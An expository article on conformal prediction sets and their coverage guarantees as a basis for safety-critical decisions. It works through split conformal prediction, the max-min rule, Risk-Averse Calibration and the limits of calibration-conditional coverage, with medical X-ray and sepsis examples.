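# Prediction sets as a basis for safety-critical automated decisions, and the limits of their guarantees

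## What a calibrated prediction set promises, and why it is relied on

A prediction set is a set of possible outcomes that a method outputs for one case instead of a single prediction. A diagnostic system might output "pneumonia or pulmonary embolism" instead of "pneumonia", and a driving system might output a patch of road where a pedestrian could be in two seconds. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use held-out cases with known outcomes to size such sets so that they contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, commonly 90% or 95%. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research team developed the first versions in the 1990s. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) describe it as now a mainstream way for machine-learning researchers to quantify uncertainty.

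Much of the interest in prediction sets comes from people who want to use them to make decisions in hospitals and around moving machines. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as engineered systems whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. In such systems, harm comes to one patient or one pedestrian at a time, but the rate that conformal prediction guarantees is an average over many cases. The central difficulty of the subject is how much a guarantee about the average can support a decision about a particular case, which depends heavily on what exactly the guarantee covers.

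### Why a best guess is not enough to act on

An automated decision involves four distinct things. The *features* are what the system knows before it acts, such as a patient's age, symptoms and blood tests, or a robot's camera images. The *outcome* is what is still unknown at that point, such as the patient's disease or a pedestrian's next position. The *action* is what the system does, and the *utility* is a number for how good that action is under a given outcome. Roboticists usually work with a loss, which is utility with the sign reversed.

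A hypothetical patient arrives short of breath. A model gives pneumonia a probability of 50%, a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) 41% and heart failure 9%. Sending the patient home with antibiotics has utility 10 if the patient has pneumonia, −100 if there is a clot and −20 if the heart is failing. Ordering a scan first has utility 7 whatever the disease. A system that acts only on the most likely diagnosis, pneumonia, sends the patient home and ignores the 41% probability of a clot.

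One obvious fix is to keep the probabilities and choose the action with the highest average utility. Antibiotics then score 5 − 41 − 1.8 = −37.8, so the scan is much the better choice. This works if about 41 in 100 patients given a 41% probability of a clot have one, but often the numbers don't match. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) points out that medical models remain prone to poor calibration, meaning that their stated probabilities don't match how often they are right. If the model had put pneumonia at 97%, the clot at 1% and heart failure at 2% for the same patient, antibiotics would have scored 8.3 and the patient would have been sent home. The calculation has no way to detect such an error. Conformal prediction adds a check by comparing the model's numbers with cases where the answer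 is already known.

### Building the set

The version in widest use is split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. The textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, sets it out in essentially these steps:

1. Divide the labelled data into two parts and train a model, of any kind, on one of them. The other part, with n cases, is the calibration set.
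2. Choose a score s(x, y): a number saying how badly outcome y fits the model's prediction for features x. Compute it for every calibration case, using the true outcome.
3. Pick a miscoverage level α, the failure probability allowed. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. (The brackets mean "round up".)
4. For a new case, go through the possible outcomes and put into the set every one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

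Suppose there are nine calibration patients and α is 0.2, for a target of 80%. Let the score be one minus the probability that the model gave to the true disease, so that a confident correct prediction scores near 0 and a confident wrong one near 1. The nine scores, sorted, are 0.03, 0.06, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.34, 0.47, 0.62 and 0.85. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth smallest, 0.62. For the breathless patient:

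| Possible outcome | Model's probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.41 | 0.59 | yes |
| Heart failure | 0.09 | 0.91 | no |

A patient for whom the model gave pneumonia 97% would get the set {pneumonia}. Set size is therefore a rough gauge of uncertainty, but with this particular score, a very uncertain model can produce an empty set. If the model split its probability 36%, 33% and 31%, all three scores would exceed 0.62 and the set would be empty. An empty set always misses, and those misses count toward the 20%.

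Very small calibration sets have a different problem. At α = 0.05, the threshold for the nine patients would be the tenth-smallest score, which does not exist. By convention the threshold is then infinite and the prediction set contains every possible outcome, so the guarantee holds but the set is uninformative. A finite threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, which is 19 for 95% coverage.

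For numerical outcomes, the usual score is the distance between the true value and the model's prediction, which gives every case an interval of the same width. A fixed width is crude when some patients' outcomes are much harder to predict than others'. Dividing the distance by an estimate of the local noise gives wider intervals for the hard cases. Another option, conformalized quantile regression, takes the lower and upper limits estimated by the model and moves both outwards or inwards by whatever amount the calibration cases require. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in practice, but it doesn't affect whether the guarantee holds. A useless score yields huge sets that still contain the true value often enough, so reaching the target rate is poor evidence that a system is useful.

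### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. This is slightly weaker than assuming they are independent and identically distributed, because draws without replacement from a finite list of patients are exchangeable but not independent. If the patients changed steadily over time, the cases would no longer be exchangeable.

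The calibration scores are S₁, …, Sₙ, and Sₙ₊₁ is the score that the new case gets at its true outcome. We can't compute Sₙ₊₁ until that outcome is known, but the set contains the outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no higher than the threshold. Because the training data played no part in calibration, the score is a fixed function that treats all n+1 cases alike. So if the cases are exchangeable, the scores are too.

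Suppose first that no two scores tie, and line up all n+1 in order. Every ordering is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n+1. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The new score is at or below the k-th smallest *calibration* score exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie beneath it, in other words when its rank among all n+1 is at most k. Hence

P(true outcome in the set) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

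In the example, the new patient's score is equally likely to fall in any of ten places, eight of which lead to coverage, so the probability of coverage is exactly 80%. Rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1) to the target, and ties can only increase coverage.

The "+1" is needed to reach the promised coverage. With ten calibration cases and α = 0.2, the correct threshold is the ninth-smallest score, which gives coverage of 9/11, about 82%. Without the "+1", the threshold would be the eighth-smallest score, which covers eight of the ten calibration cases but gives coverage of only 8/11, about 73%, for a new case. The same proof explains why the calibration cases have to stay out of training. A model fits the cases it was trained on better than new ones, so the calibration scores would be too low, and so would the threshold. The new case's score would no longer be equally likely to take any rank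 among them.

The prediction set is also the result of a statistical test. Each candidate outcome's p-value is the share of the n+1 scores, including the candidate's own, that are at least as large as the candidate's. In the example, the p-value is 3/10 for the embolism and 1/10 for heart failure. The set contains the candidates whose p-value exceeds α. The test therefore excludes an outcome if it would make the new case look too unusual compared with the old ones. Some applications use the test without building a set.

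Splitting the data leaves the model fewer cases to learn from. An older variant, full conformal prediction, avoids the split by retraining the model for every candidate outcome of every new case, which is rarely practical with large neural networks.

### What the probability averages over

The guarantee just proved is called marginal coverage. Its probability is over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new case, including the new case's features and outcome. This is easy to forget once a system produces a prediction set for a particular patient.

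Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) give the standard illustration in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor tells a patient that, given their age, family history and symptoms, a drug should lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. With 95% marginal coverage, such statements are right for 95% of patients overall, but they could still be wrong for every patient under 25. If under-25s are 4% of the clinic's patients and the intervals are right for 99% of everyone else, overall coverage is 95.04%, so the guarantee still holds. The young patient wants conditional coverage, a 95% chance that the interval is right given their own features. No method can guarantee this with intervals of useful length unless it makes assumptions about the data.

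The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but a hospital usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold on thousands of patients. Kladny and colleagues stress that this threshold's coverage can be well below the target when the calibration set is small.

### Why high-stakes users rely on it anyway

The method is popular despite those gaps, in large part because its proof doesn't depend on how the model works. The same few lines of code work for a linear regression or a neural network with billions of parameters, even one whose vendor won't reveal how it works, provided that the model outputs something a score can use. The guarantee is also distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever distribution the data come from, as long as the data are exchangeable. Older ways of making prediction intervals typically assume a bell curve or a smooth relationship between features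 and outcome, which nobody can verify for a modern model trained on hospital records.

The guarantee also holds for finite samples, whereas many guarantees in classical statistics hold only in the limit of infinite data. People can read too much into this advantage. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies study, says in the academies' article *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings* that machine-learning researchers may be content with 95 or 97% performance, while safety-critical engineers aim for error rates around 10⁻⁹. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a prediction set can miss the true outcome without causing an accident. Still, by the 1/α − 1 rule, a non-trivial set with a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ would require just under a billion labelled calibration cases. Conformal prediction therefore works well for certifying moderate error rates but is of little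 use on its own for certifying extremely low ones.

Prediction sets appeal to planners because a planner can use them directly as regions to avoid, whereas a probability distribution over everything a pedestrian might do is awkward to plan around. If every pedestrian stays inside their predicted region and the robot's path avoids those regions, there is no collision. The chance of avoiding a collision is therefore at least the probability that all the regions are correct, provided the robot's path doesn't change how people move. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, attribute the method's popularity in robotics to this kind of guarantee. They also note that the sets must hold for all the relevant outcomes at once. If twenty pedestrians each have a separate 95% region and misses are independent, all twenty will be inside their regions only about 36%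 of the time. Raising that joint probability to 95% requires much larger regions, which leave the robot hardly able to move. Lekeufack and colleagues consider the requirement excessive for many systems.

### Where it is in use, and who asks for it

Most published applications are still research demonstrations. In pathology, Kladny and colleagues show a microscope image of colon tissue for which the method returned two labels, "normal colon mucosa" (the correct one) and "cancer-associated stroma". Other groups have applied conformal methods to skin images and to the automatic drafting of radiology reports. Robot navigation among pedestrians is also an active research area, though the experiments by Lekeufack and colleagues are simulations, one of them built on drone footage of real people.

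*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. Before the model computes a risk score, a conformal step applies the test of strangeness by comparing the patient's data with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients. If the data do not conform, the system labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no score. On records from two US health systems, the model raised roughly 77 to 85% fewer false alarms than baseline models.

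The University of California San Diego's hospital system then put COMPOSER into two emergency departments, where it triggered alerts to nurses. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, found that 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital after the launch, against the 11.4% expected from earlier trends. The study was a before-and-after comparison without randomisation, and the fall was statistically significant at only one of the two sites. It also measured the combined effect of model, alert and nurse, so the contribution of the conformal step is unknown. COMPOSER refuses to score unfamiliar cases, but it does not produce a set of diagnoses with a coverage guarantee.

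Official guidance also supports reporting uncertainty, but it asks for less than the mathematical guarantee. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare, recommends that tools provide calibrated uncertainty estimates to show users how much confidence a result deserves. The guideline was developed over two years by 117 experts from 50 countries, who "highly recommended" the quality-control item containing this advice for any tool meant for deployment. Every item in the guideline passed its final vote with under 5% disagreement. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, already treats calibrated uncertainty as part of their everyday duties with AI. But *FUTURE-AI* prescribes no method, and "calibrated" can mean several things short of a coverage guarantee. The stated purpose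 of the estimates is to inform the user, and the guideline leaves open what the user or the machine should then do.

That gap appears in practice. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low risk score. The coverage guarantee applies only to the set, and two more steps determine how the set affects a patient's health. First, a rule has to turn the set into an action, for example by choosing the action whose worst utility over the set is highest. Second, the effect of that action depends on the outcome that actually occurs, which may lie outside the set. For the breathless patient, the set {pneumonia, pulmonary embolism} leads to a scan, but how much the scan helps depends on the actual condition, which may be the heart failure that the set left out.

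## How a prediction set becomes an action

In early 2024 the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht published a series of blog posts questioning whether coverage guarantees help anyone make a decision. *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (Hullman, 2024) reviews his objections. Some concerned known limits of the guarantee, which holds only on average and allows sets too large to be useful. Others concerned how predictions are used in decisions. Acting on a prediction often changes the population, so new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Recht also wrote that "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct" where people can correct a bad action later.

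Hullman accepted these limitations but not the conclusion. A hurried doctor who sees a set of diagnoses may notice one they would otherwise have overlooked. How useful that is depends on the decision, how the set was constructed, and what the doctor would have done without it. One reader commented on the post that a wrong diagnosis is often hard to correct, because the remaining choices are usually worse than the original ones.

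Experiments with people have had mixed results. In a later post, Hullman described a study from her lab in which people labelled images with no help, with a model's top guess, with its top ten guesses or with a 95% conformal set. On images like those in the training data, the sets had little advantage over the simpler displays and lowered accuracy for some kinds of image. On altered images unlike the training data, people did slightly better with the sets, even though the sets averaged about 61 labels for the harder images. Another group, commenting on Hullman's first post, reported a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets of the same coverage. A year later, in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) still called the value of the sets for human decisions "elusive", because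 coverage has no clear relationship to what decision makers want or how they choose.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) started with what a cautious decision maker wants and worked out what that person needs to know. They found that the person needs a prediction set and one particular rule for acting on it.

### A floor under the utility

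Let a(x) be the action that a policy takes for a case with features x, and let u(a, y) be the utility of action a under outcome y. The policy also attaches a number ν(x) to each case before anyone knows the outcome. Kiyani and colleagues call ν a utility certificate if

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

With probability at least 1 − α, the action's utility is at least as high as its certificate. For the breathless patient of the previous section, a scan has utility 7 under every diagnosis, so a certificate of 7 is certain to hold. Antibiotics could have a utility of −100, so a certificate for them that is certain to hold could be no higher than −100.

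A low enough certificate is always valid, just as a set containing every outcome always has full coverage. The decision maker therefore looks for the pair of policy and certificate with the highest average certificate, E[ν(X)], among those that satisfy the condition.

This objective is a version of value at risk, a risk measure from finance. For a single case, the value at risk of an action is the highest utility it reaches with probability at least 1 − α. At α = 0.1, the value at risk of antibiotics for the breathless patient is −100, because the model puts the probability of a clot at 41%, far more than the 10% that α allows. At α = 0.45, it would rise to −20, because α would then allow for the clot. Value at risk ignores how bad the outcomes that α allows for are, which is a serious omission if the rare outcomes are the fatal ones.

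Choosing the action with the highest value at risk for each patient would require that patient's true probabilities, which nobody has. Kiyani and colleagues therefore use a safety condition whose probability is an average over patients, as in conformal prediction.

### The max-min rule

Suppose first that the system knows nothing about a case except its prediction set C(x). The max-min rule finds the worst utility of each action over the set, and takes the action whose worst utility is highest. That highest worst utility,

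ν(x) = max over actions a of (min over outcomes y in C(x) of u(a, y)),

serves as the certificate. In terms of losses, the rule takes the action whose largest loss over the set is smallest.

Researchers have tried out many of these methods on one task, which uses a public collection of chest X-rays called the COVID-19 Radiography Database. Each image has one of four labels, and the system has to choose one of four actions. Kiyani and colleagues gave each combination a utility from 0 to 10. Later work, such as *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization* (2025), uses the equivalent losses, which are 10 minus the utility:

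| True label | No Action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Lung Opacity | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Pneumonia | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

If the set is {Normal}, each action's worst loss is its entry in the first row, and the rule chooses No Action, with a loss of 0. If the set is {Normal, Pneumonia}, the worst losses are 10 for No Action, 8 for Antibiotics, 8 for Quarantine and 6 for Additional Testing, so the rule chooses Additional Testing, with a certificate of 10 − 6 = 4.

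Under this matrix, the max-min rule means acting on the diagnosis when the set contains only one label and choosing Additional Testing when it contains two or more. Once the set contains Normal and any other label, adding more labels leaves the certificate at 4.

Kiyani and colleagues had ChatGPT draw up the losses in their matrix, with references to clinical guidelines, and they present the matrix as a proof of concept. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) uses the same sixteen losses and reports that a respiratory clinician specified and confirmed them. Because the values are identical, the clinician probably endorsed the existing numbers rather than arriving at them independently.

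The argument for judging actions by the worst outcome in the set is that coverage fixes the total probability the sets contain, but not how it is divided among the outcomes in a set. Under any other rule, the true outcome could always be the one in the set that is worst for the chosen action. Coverage would still be 100%, so the guarantee doesn't rule this out. Kiyani and colleagues use this argument to show that, for α below 0.5, no rule based on the sets alone has a better worst case than max-min. This result is modest on its own, because a real system usually has the model's probabilities as well as the set, and ignoring them seems wasteful.

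### Why a set is enough

Their main theorem resolves that worry. It shows that, for this objective, the max-min rule with well-designed sets does as well as the best policy available to someone who knows the full distribution of the data. Both directions of the proof are short.

The first direction goes from sets to safe policies. Take any sets with coverage of at least 1 − α, apply the max-min rule, and let ν(x) be the max-min value. If the true outcome is in the set, then

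u(a(X), Y) ≥ min over y in C(X) of u(a(X), y) = ν(X).

The outcome is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, so the certificate holds at least that often. It may hold more often. The breathless patient's scan, for example, still has its certified utility of 7 if the disease is heart failure, which the prediction set left out. (Kiyani and colleagues write an equals sign between the two probabilities at this step, where in general only "at least" is true. The slip does not affect the theorem.)

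The other direction starts with any policy a and certificate ν that satisfy the safety condition, however someone arrived at them. Define the set

C(x) = {y : u(a(x), y) ≥ ν(x)},

which contains the outcomes under which the certificate holds. For example, Additional Testing with a certificate of 7 corresponds to the set {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung Opacity}. The true outcome is in C(X) exactly when the utility is at least ν(X), so these sets have coverage of at least 1 − α. And since a(x) has a utility of at least ν(x) for every outcome in the set, the best worst-case utility over the set is at least ν(x) too. The max-min rule may end up with a different action from the original policy, but never with a lower certificate.

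C(x) is empty if ν(x) is higher than any utility that a(x) can achieve. The proof then adds one outcome to the set, the one that allows the highest utility of all. This can't reduce coverage, and it makes the max-min value at least as high as ν(x). Empty sets can arise because the safety condition lets a policy give some patients certificates that are certain to fail, as long as the total probability of failure is at most α.

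Since neither direction lowers the average certificate, the best policy and the best sets reach the same average. *Certified Decisions* (2025) contains a similar result from econometrics, where the sets cover an unknown model parameter instead of the next outcome. For any reasonable decision with a certificate, minimising the worst loss over some confidence set does at least as well.

The theorem partly resolves the doubt about usefulness, because it identifies a goal for which a prediction set contains all the relevant information. But it applies only to sets designed around a particular utility function, and ordinary conformal sets are not designed that way. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) also points out that the result applies to standard problems with a single outcome that the action doesn't change. The theorem therefore leaves Recht's objection about decisions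 that alter the population unresolved.

### Risk-Averse Calibration

To find good sets in practice, Kiyani and colleagues developed an algorithm called Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC). It exploits the fact that only the average coverage has to reach 1 − α, so some cases can have more coverage than others. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a clear X-ray and half an ambiguous one, with these probabilities:

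| | Normal | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Lung Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear X-ray | 93% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Ambiguous X-ray | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

Let α be 0.05. If every patient must have 95% coverage, the clinic sends everyone for tests, with a certificate of 4, because {Normal} has only 93% coverage even for the clear X-rays. If only the average must reach 95%, the clinic could use {Normal} for the clear X-rays, with a certificate of 10, and the set of all four labels for the ambiguous ones, with 100% coverage and a certificate of 4. Average coverage is then 96.5%, and the average certificate rises from 4 to 7.

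RAC finds such allocations as follows:

1. For each case x and each coverage level t from 0 to 1, compute θ(x, t), the highest certificate available if the set must contain the outcome with probability t. This is the highest value at risk among the actions, with 1 − t in place of α. For an ambiguous X-ray, θ is 10 up to t = 0.55 and 4 from there on.
2. Choose a number β that acts as a reward per unit of coverage, and give each case the t that maximises θ(x, t) + βt. At β = 20, a clear X-ray scores 10 + 18.6 = 28.6 with {Normal} and 4 + 20 = 24 with all four labels, so it keeps the small set. An ambiguous X-ray scores 10 + 11 = 21 with {Normal} and 24 with all four, so it gets the large one.
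3. Put into each case's set the outcomes for which the chosen action has a utility of at least θ(x, t).
4. Use the calibration set to tune β. For a new case, go through the candidate outcomes one at a time. Add the new case to the n calibration cases as if the candidate were its true outcome, and find the smallest β at which the sets contain the outcomes of at least a share 1 − α of these n + 1 cases. The candidate goes into the final set if the new case's own set at that β contains it.
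5. Apply the max-min rule to the final set.

In the example, any β between about 13 and 86 gives the allocation described above. Kiyani and colleagues prove that a single β for all cases can achieve the best possible average certificate if the features have a continuous distribution. That result assumes the true probabilities are known. In practice, steps 1 to 3 use the model's estimates, and a poor model leads to lower certificates.

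The coverage guarantee holds for any model, for much the same reason as in split conformal prediction. When the candidate in step 4 is the true outcome, all n + 1 cases play the same role in choosing β. The new case is therefore as likely as any other to be among the covered ones, which make up at least 1 − α of the total.

RAC can drop an outcome from the prediction set as the required coverage goes up, whereas split conformal prediction ranks outcomes by a fixed score and can only add more as the threshold rises. For example, suppose a patient has a 40% probability of pneumonia, 35% of COVID-19, 20% of lung opacity and 5% of a normal X-ray. For coverage up to 40%, the best set is {Pneumonia}, which leads to Antibiotics with a certificate of 10. Between 40 and 55%, it is {COVID-19, Lung Opacity}, which leads to Additional Testing with a certificate of 8. Pneumonia drops out because the best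 action has changed.

### What the experiments found

For the X-ray experiment, Kiyani and colleagues split the images at random into 70% for training, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing, and fine-tuned Inception-v3, an image classifier. They compared RAC with four alternatives. Three applied the max-min rule to conformal sets built from existing scores, and the fourth recalibrated the model's probabilities and took the action with the highest expected utility.

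All the set-based systems met their coverage targets. RAC had the highest average certificate at every α tested and a higher average utility than the other set-based systems. The expected-utility system had the highest average utility, but it took No Action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. RAC at α = 0.02 took No Action in less than 10% of these cases, and its average utility was less than 5% lower.

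The 60% figure is probably due in large part to the classifier. Under this loss matrix, No Action can have the highest expected utility only if the probability of Normal is above 7/13, or about 54%. So for most of the COVID-19 patients, the recalibrated probability of Normal was above that threshold. A better classifier would make fewer such errors, leaving fewer for RAC to prevent.

Set size is a poor measure of success here. Any set with two or more labels leads to tests, so extra labels often do little or no harm. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) ran RAC on the same task at α = 0.05, and its sets contained 3.25 of the four labels on average, which would usually count as a bad result.

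The other experiment used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. The utility of recommending a film was its rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it was 0. At α = 0.05, RAC recommended 75% fewer films that the user had rated 1 or 2 than the expected-utility system did, but its average utility was 15% lower. Caution therefore reduced average utility much more than it did in the X-ray task. Kiyani and colleagues suggest that practitioners plot such trade-offs for several values of α before choosing one.

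The design of the sets may matter more than the rule for acting on them. In *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, Wang and Dobriban (2026) tested a rule that also accounts for losses outside the set. Their rule and max-min performed almost identically on the X-ray task under the loss matrix above when the conformal sets were designed without regard to the decision. Wang and Dobriban expected this because that matrix has no extreme penalty for severe mistakes.

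### When calibrated probabilities are the better tool

Someone who wants the highest expected utility needs calibrated probabilities instead of a prediction set. An action's expected utility is a weighted sum of the outcome probabilities, so if the forecast probabilities match the actual frequencies among cases that get the same forecast, the calculated expected utility is right. The best policy that uses only the forecast is then to take the action with the highest calculated expected utility, which decision theorists call the best response.

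Full calibration is rarely practical when there are many outcomes, because there are too many possible forecasts to check. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues introduced a weaker requirement called decision calibration, under which forecasts have to be right on average only among the cases for which they lead to the same action. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that this is enough for the best response to remain the best policy in the worst case. It also notes that one forecaster can be decision-calibrated for many decision makers at once. RAC, by contrast, builds one utility function into its sets, so a hospital and a public health agency with different priorities would each need their own sets. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one system could serve many risk-averse users.

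The two approaches can disagree about the same patient. Suppose an X-ray has a 70% probability of being normal and a 30% probability of showing COVID-19. No Action has an expected utility of 7 and Additional Testing has an expected utility of 5.2, so the best response is No Action. The prediction set {Normal, COVID-19} leads to Additional Testing instead.

Doing nothing would score better on average over many such patients. If a doctor still prefers the tests because they think the matrix understates the harm of a missed infection, the obvious remedy is to raise that loss and keep maximising expected utility. Using value at risk makes sense only if the rate of bad results matters separately from the average, as it might to a hospital that has promised to keep serious errors below some level.

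The action that the max-min rule chooses for a given set depends only on how the losses rank. If the loss for missing COVID-19 were 100 instead of 10, every set would still lead to the same action. This is useful when experts agree on the ranking but not on the numbers. However, the choice does not reflect how much worse the worst outcome is than the next worst.

### Safe on average

Kiyani and colleagues still prove safety only on average over cases. They acknowledge this and leave guarantees for particular groups, outcomes and actions to later work. In the clinic example, coverage was 93% for clear X-rays, below the 95% target, and 100% for ambiguous ones, which brought the average up to the target. The shortfall comes from maximizing the average certificate. A small calibration set or a bad model can't explain it, because the example assumed the probabilities were correct.

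Zhu and colleagues warn that a risky action can look acceptable under such an average because other, safer decisions offset it. The clinic's certificates fail for 3.5% of patients overall, which is within the 5% allowed. But every failure involves a patient with an abnormal X-ray for whom the system chose No Action, and the failure rate among patients who get No Action is 7%.

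## Outcomes outside the set: how often and at what cost

The max-min rule accounts only for outcomes inside the prediction set, so when the true outcome lies outside it, the action can turn out far worse than its certificate. How much this matters depends on how often that happens in a deployed system, which can be more often than α, and on how large the loss is each time.

### One calibration, thousands of patients

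A hospital that calibrates only once uses the same threshold for every patient. The coverage of that threshold, called calibration-conditional coverage, is fixed and may be above or below the target. Treating more patients therefore does not average out an unlucky calibration.

If the cases are independent and no scores tie, this coverage has a known distribution. Replace each score by the share of the whole patient population that scores lower. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a threshold's coverage is simply its own share. The conformal threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, so its coverage behaves like the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Such a number follows a Beta distribution:

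coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋.

(These brackets mean "round down".) The mean is (n+1−l)/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α, so the marginal guarantee applies to the mean of this distribution. The standard deviation is about √(α(1−α)/(n+2)), so halving it takes roughly four times as many cases. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that ties can only raise coverage.

With ten calibration cases and α = 0.1, l is 1 and the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% if all ten scores come from the lowest 85% of the population, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

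Kladny and colleagues observed almost exactly this on microscope images of colon tissue, which a model had to sort into nine tissue types. They trained the model on 10,000 images, cut part of the remaining data into many small calibration sets, and measured each set's coverage on the rest. With ten cases per set, 19% of the calibrations had coverage below 85%. With 200 cases, they no longer saw such shortfalls. The Beta distribution gives these chances at a 90% target:

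| Calibration cases | Chance that coverage is below 90% | Chance that it is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 20% |
| 50 | 43% | 11% |
| 200 | 47% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 48% | under 0.001% |

More calibration data makes a large shortfall in coverage unlikely, but the chance of some shortfall rises towards one half. This chance is lower for small calibration sets mainly because their coverage is skewed. A few very poor calibrations pull the average down, so more than half have above-average coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 88 and 92% for a 90% target.

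Engineers often need separate calibrations for different parts of a problem, which can make it hard to collect a thousand cases for each. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) discuss fast machine-learning substitutes for computationally demanding physical simulations, such as models that predict stress on an aircraft. Prediction errors differ between regions of the aircraft, so engineers want intervals calibrated for each region. But when data are hard to produce, a dataset may contain few cases from any one region. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose replacing the guarantee about average coverage with one about the coverage of a single calibrated predictor, and they provide software for it.

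### Being confident in one threshold

Vladimir Vovk proved a guarantee of this kind in 2012. For split conformal prediction with independent cases, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

miss rate ≤ α + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With 1,000 cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 0.039. A hospital can therefore be 95% confident that its coverage is at least 86.1%. The extra term is the same for every α, which makes the bound weak when α is small. Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves a sharper version whose error is roughly proportional to √(α(1−α)/n), and so shrinks as α does. Calculating directly from the Beta distribution is better still:

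| Target coverage, 1,000 cases | Vovk's bound | Duchi's bound | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.1% | 87.2% | 88.4% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 98.4% |

Each entry is a coverage level that the hospital can be 95% confident of reaching. For plain split conformal prediction, there is little reason to use either bound instead of the exact calculation. The argument behind Duchi's bound is more useful because it extends to methods whose threshold varies with the patient's features.

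A hospital that wants to be 95% confident that its prediction sets reach 90% coverage has to calibrate more strictly. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) describes the simplest way, which is to subtract the extra term in Vovk's bound from α. With 1,000 calibration cases, that means running the method at α = 0.061 instead of 0.1. Under the Beta distribution, a smaller correction is enough: the hospital can use the 916th-smallest score as its threshold instead of the 901st, which corresponds to α of about 0.085. The sets become slightly larger. The smallest workable calibration set also grows from nine cases to 29, because 0.9ⁿ first drops below 0.05 at n = 29.

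Some other conformal methods can't offer this kind of confidence. Bian and Barber studied full conformal prediction, which retrains the model for every candidate outcome, and the jackknife+, which trains one model per data point with that point left out. Both make better use of scarce data than splitting does. But for each method, Bian and Barber constructed a learning algorithm with which roughly a share α of datasets lead to almost no coverage and the rest to almost complete coverage, so the average is still about 1 − α. The algorithms are contrived, so they are no evidence that ordinary models behave this badly, but they rule out a guarantee that holds for every model. For a safety-critical system that its operator calibrates once, this is a good reason to split the data, even though splitting uses the data less efficiently.

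### Very low failure targets

The 1/α − 1 rule requires 999,999 calibration cases for an α of one in a million. With that many, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration set, so a single odd case can determine it. The chance that the system's true miss rate is above one in a million is (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. Reaching 95% confidence that the rate meets the target takes about three million cases, all correctly labeled and drawn from the same population as the future patients.

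*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) presents a method intended to work with fewer calibration cases. It is designed for events such as floods, where a missed outcome is itself the disaster and regulators may demand very high confidence. The method fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tails of other distributions, to the largest calibration scores and extends the curve past the largest score observed. Because the fitted curve is uncertain, the method sets the threshold at the upper end of a confidence interval. In a test on one-day-ahead forecasts of river flow, it improved on ordinary conformal intervals, which were either infinitely wide or missed too often.

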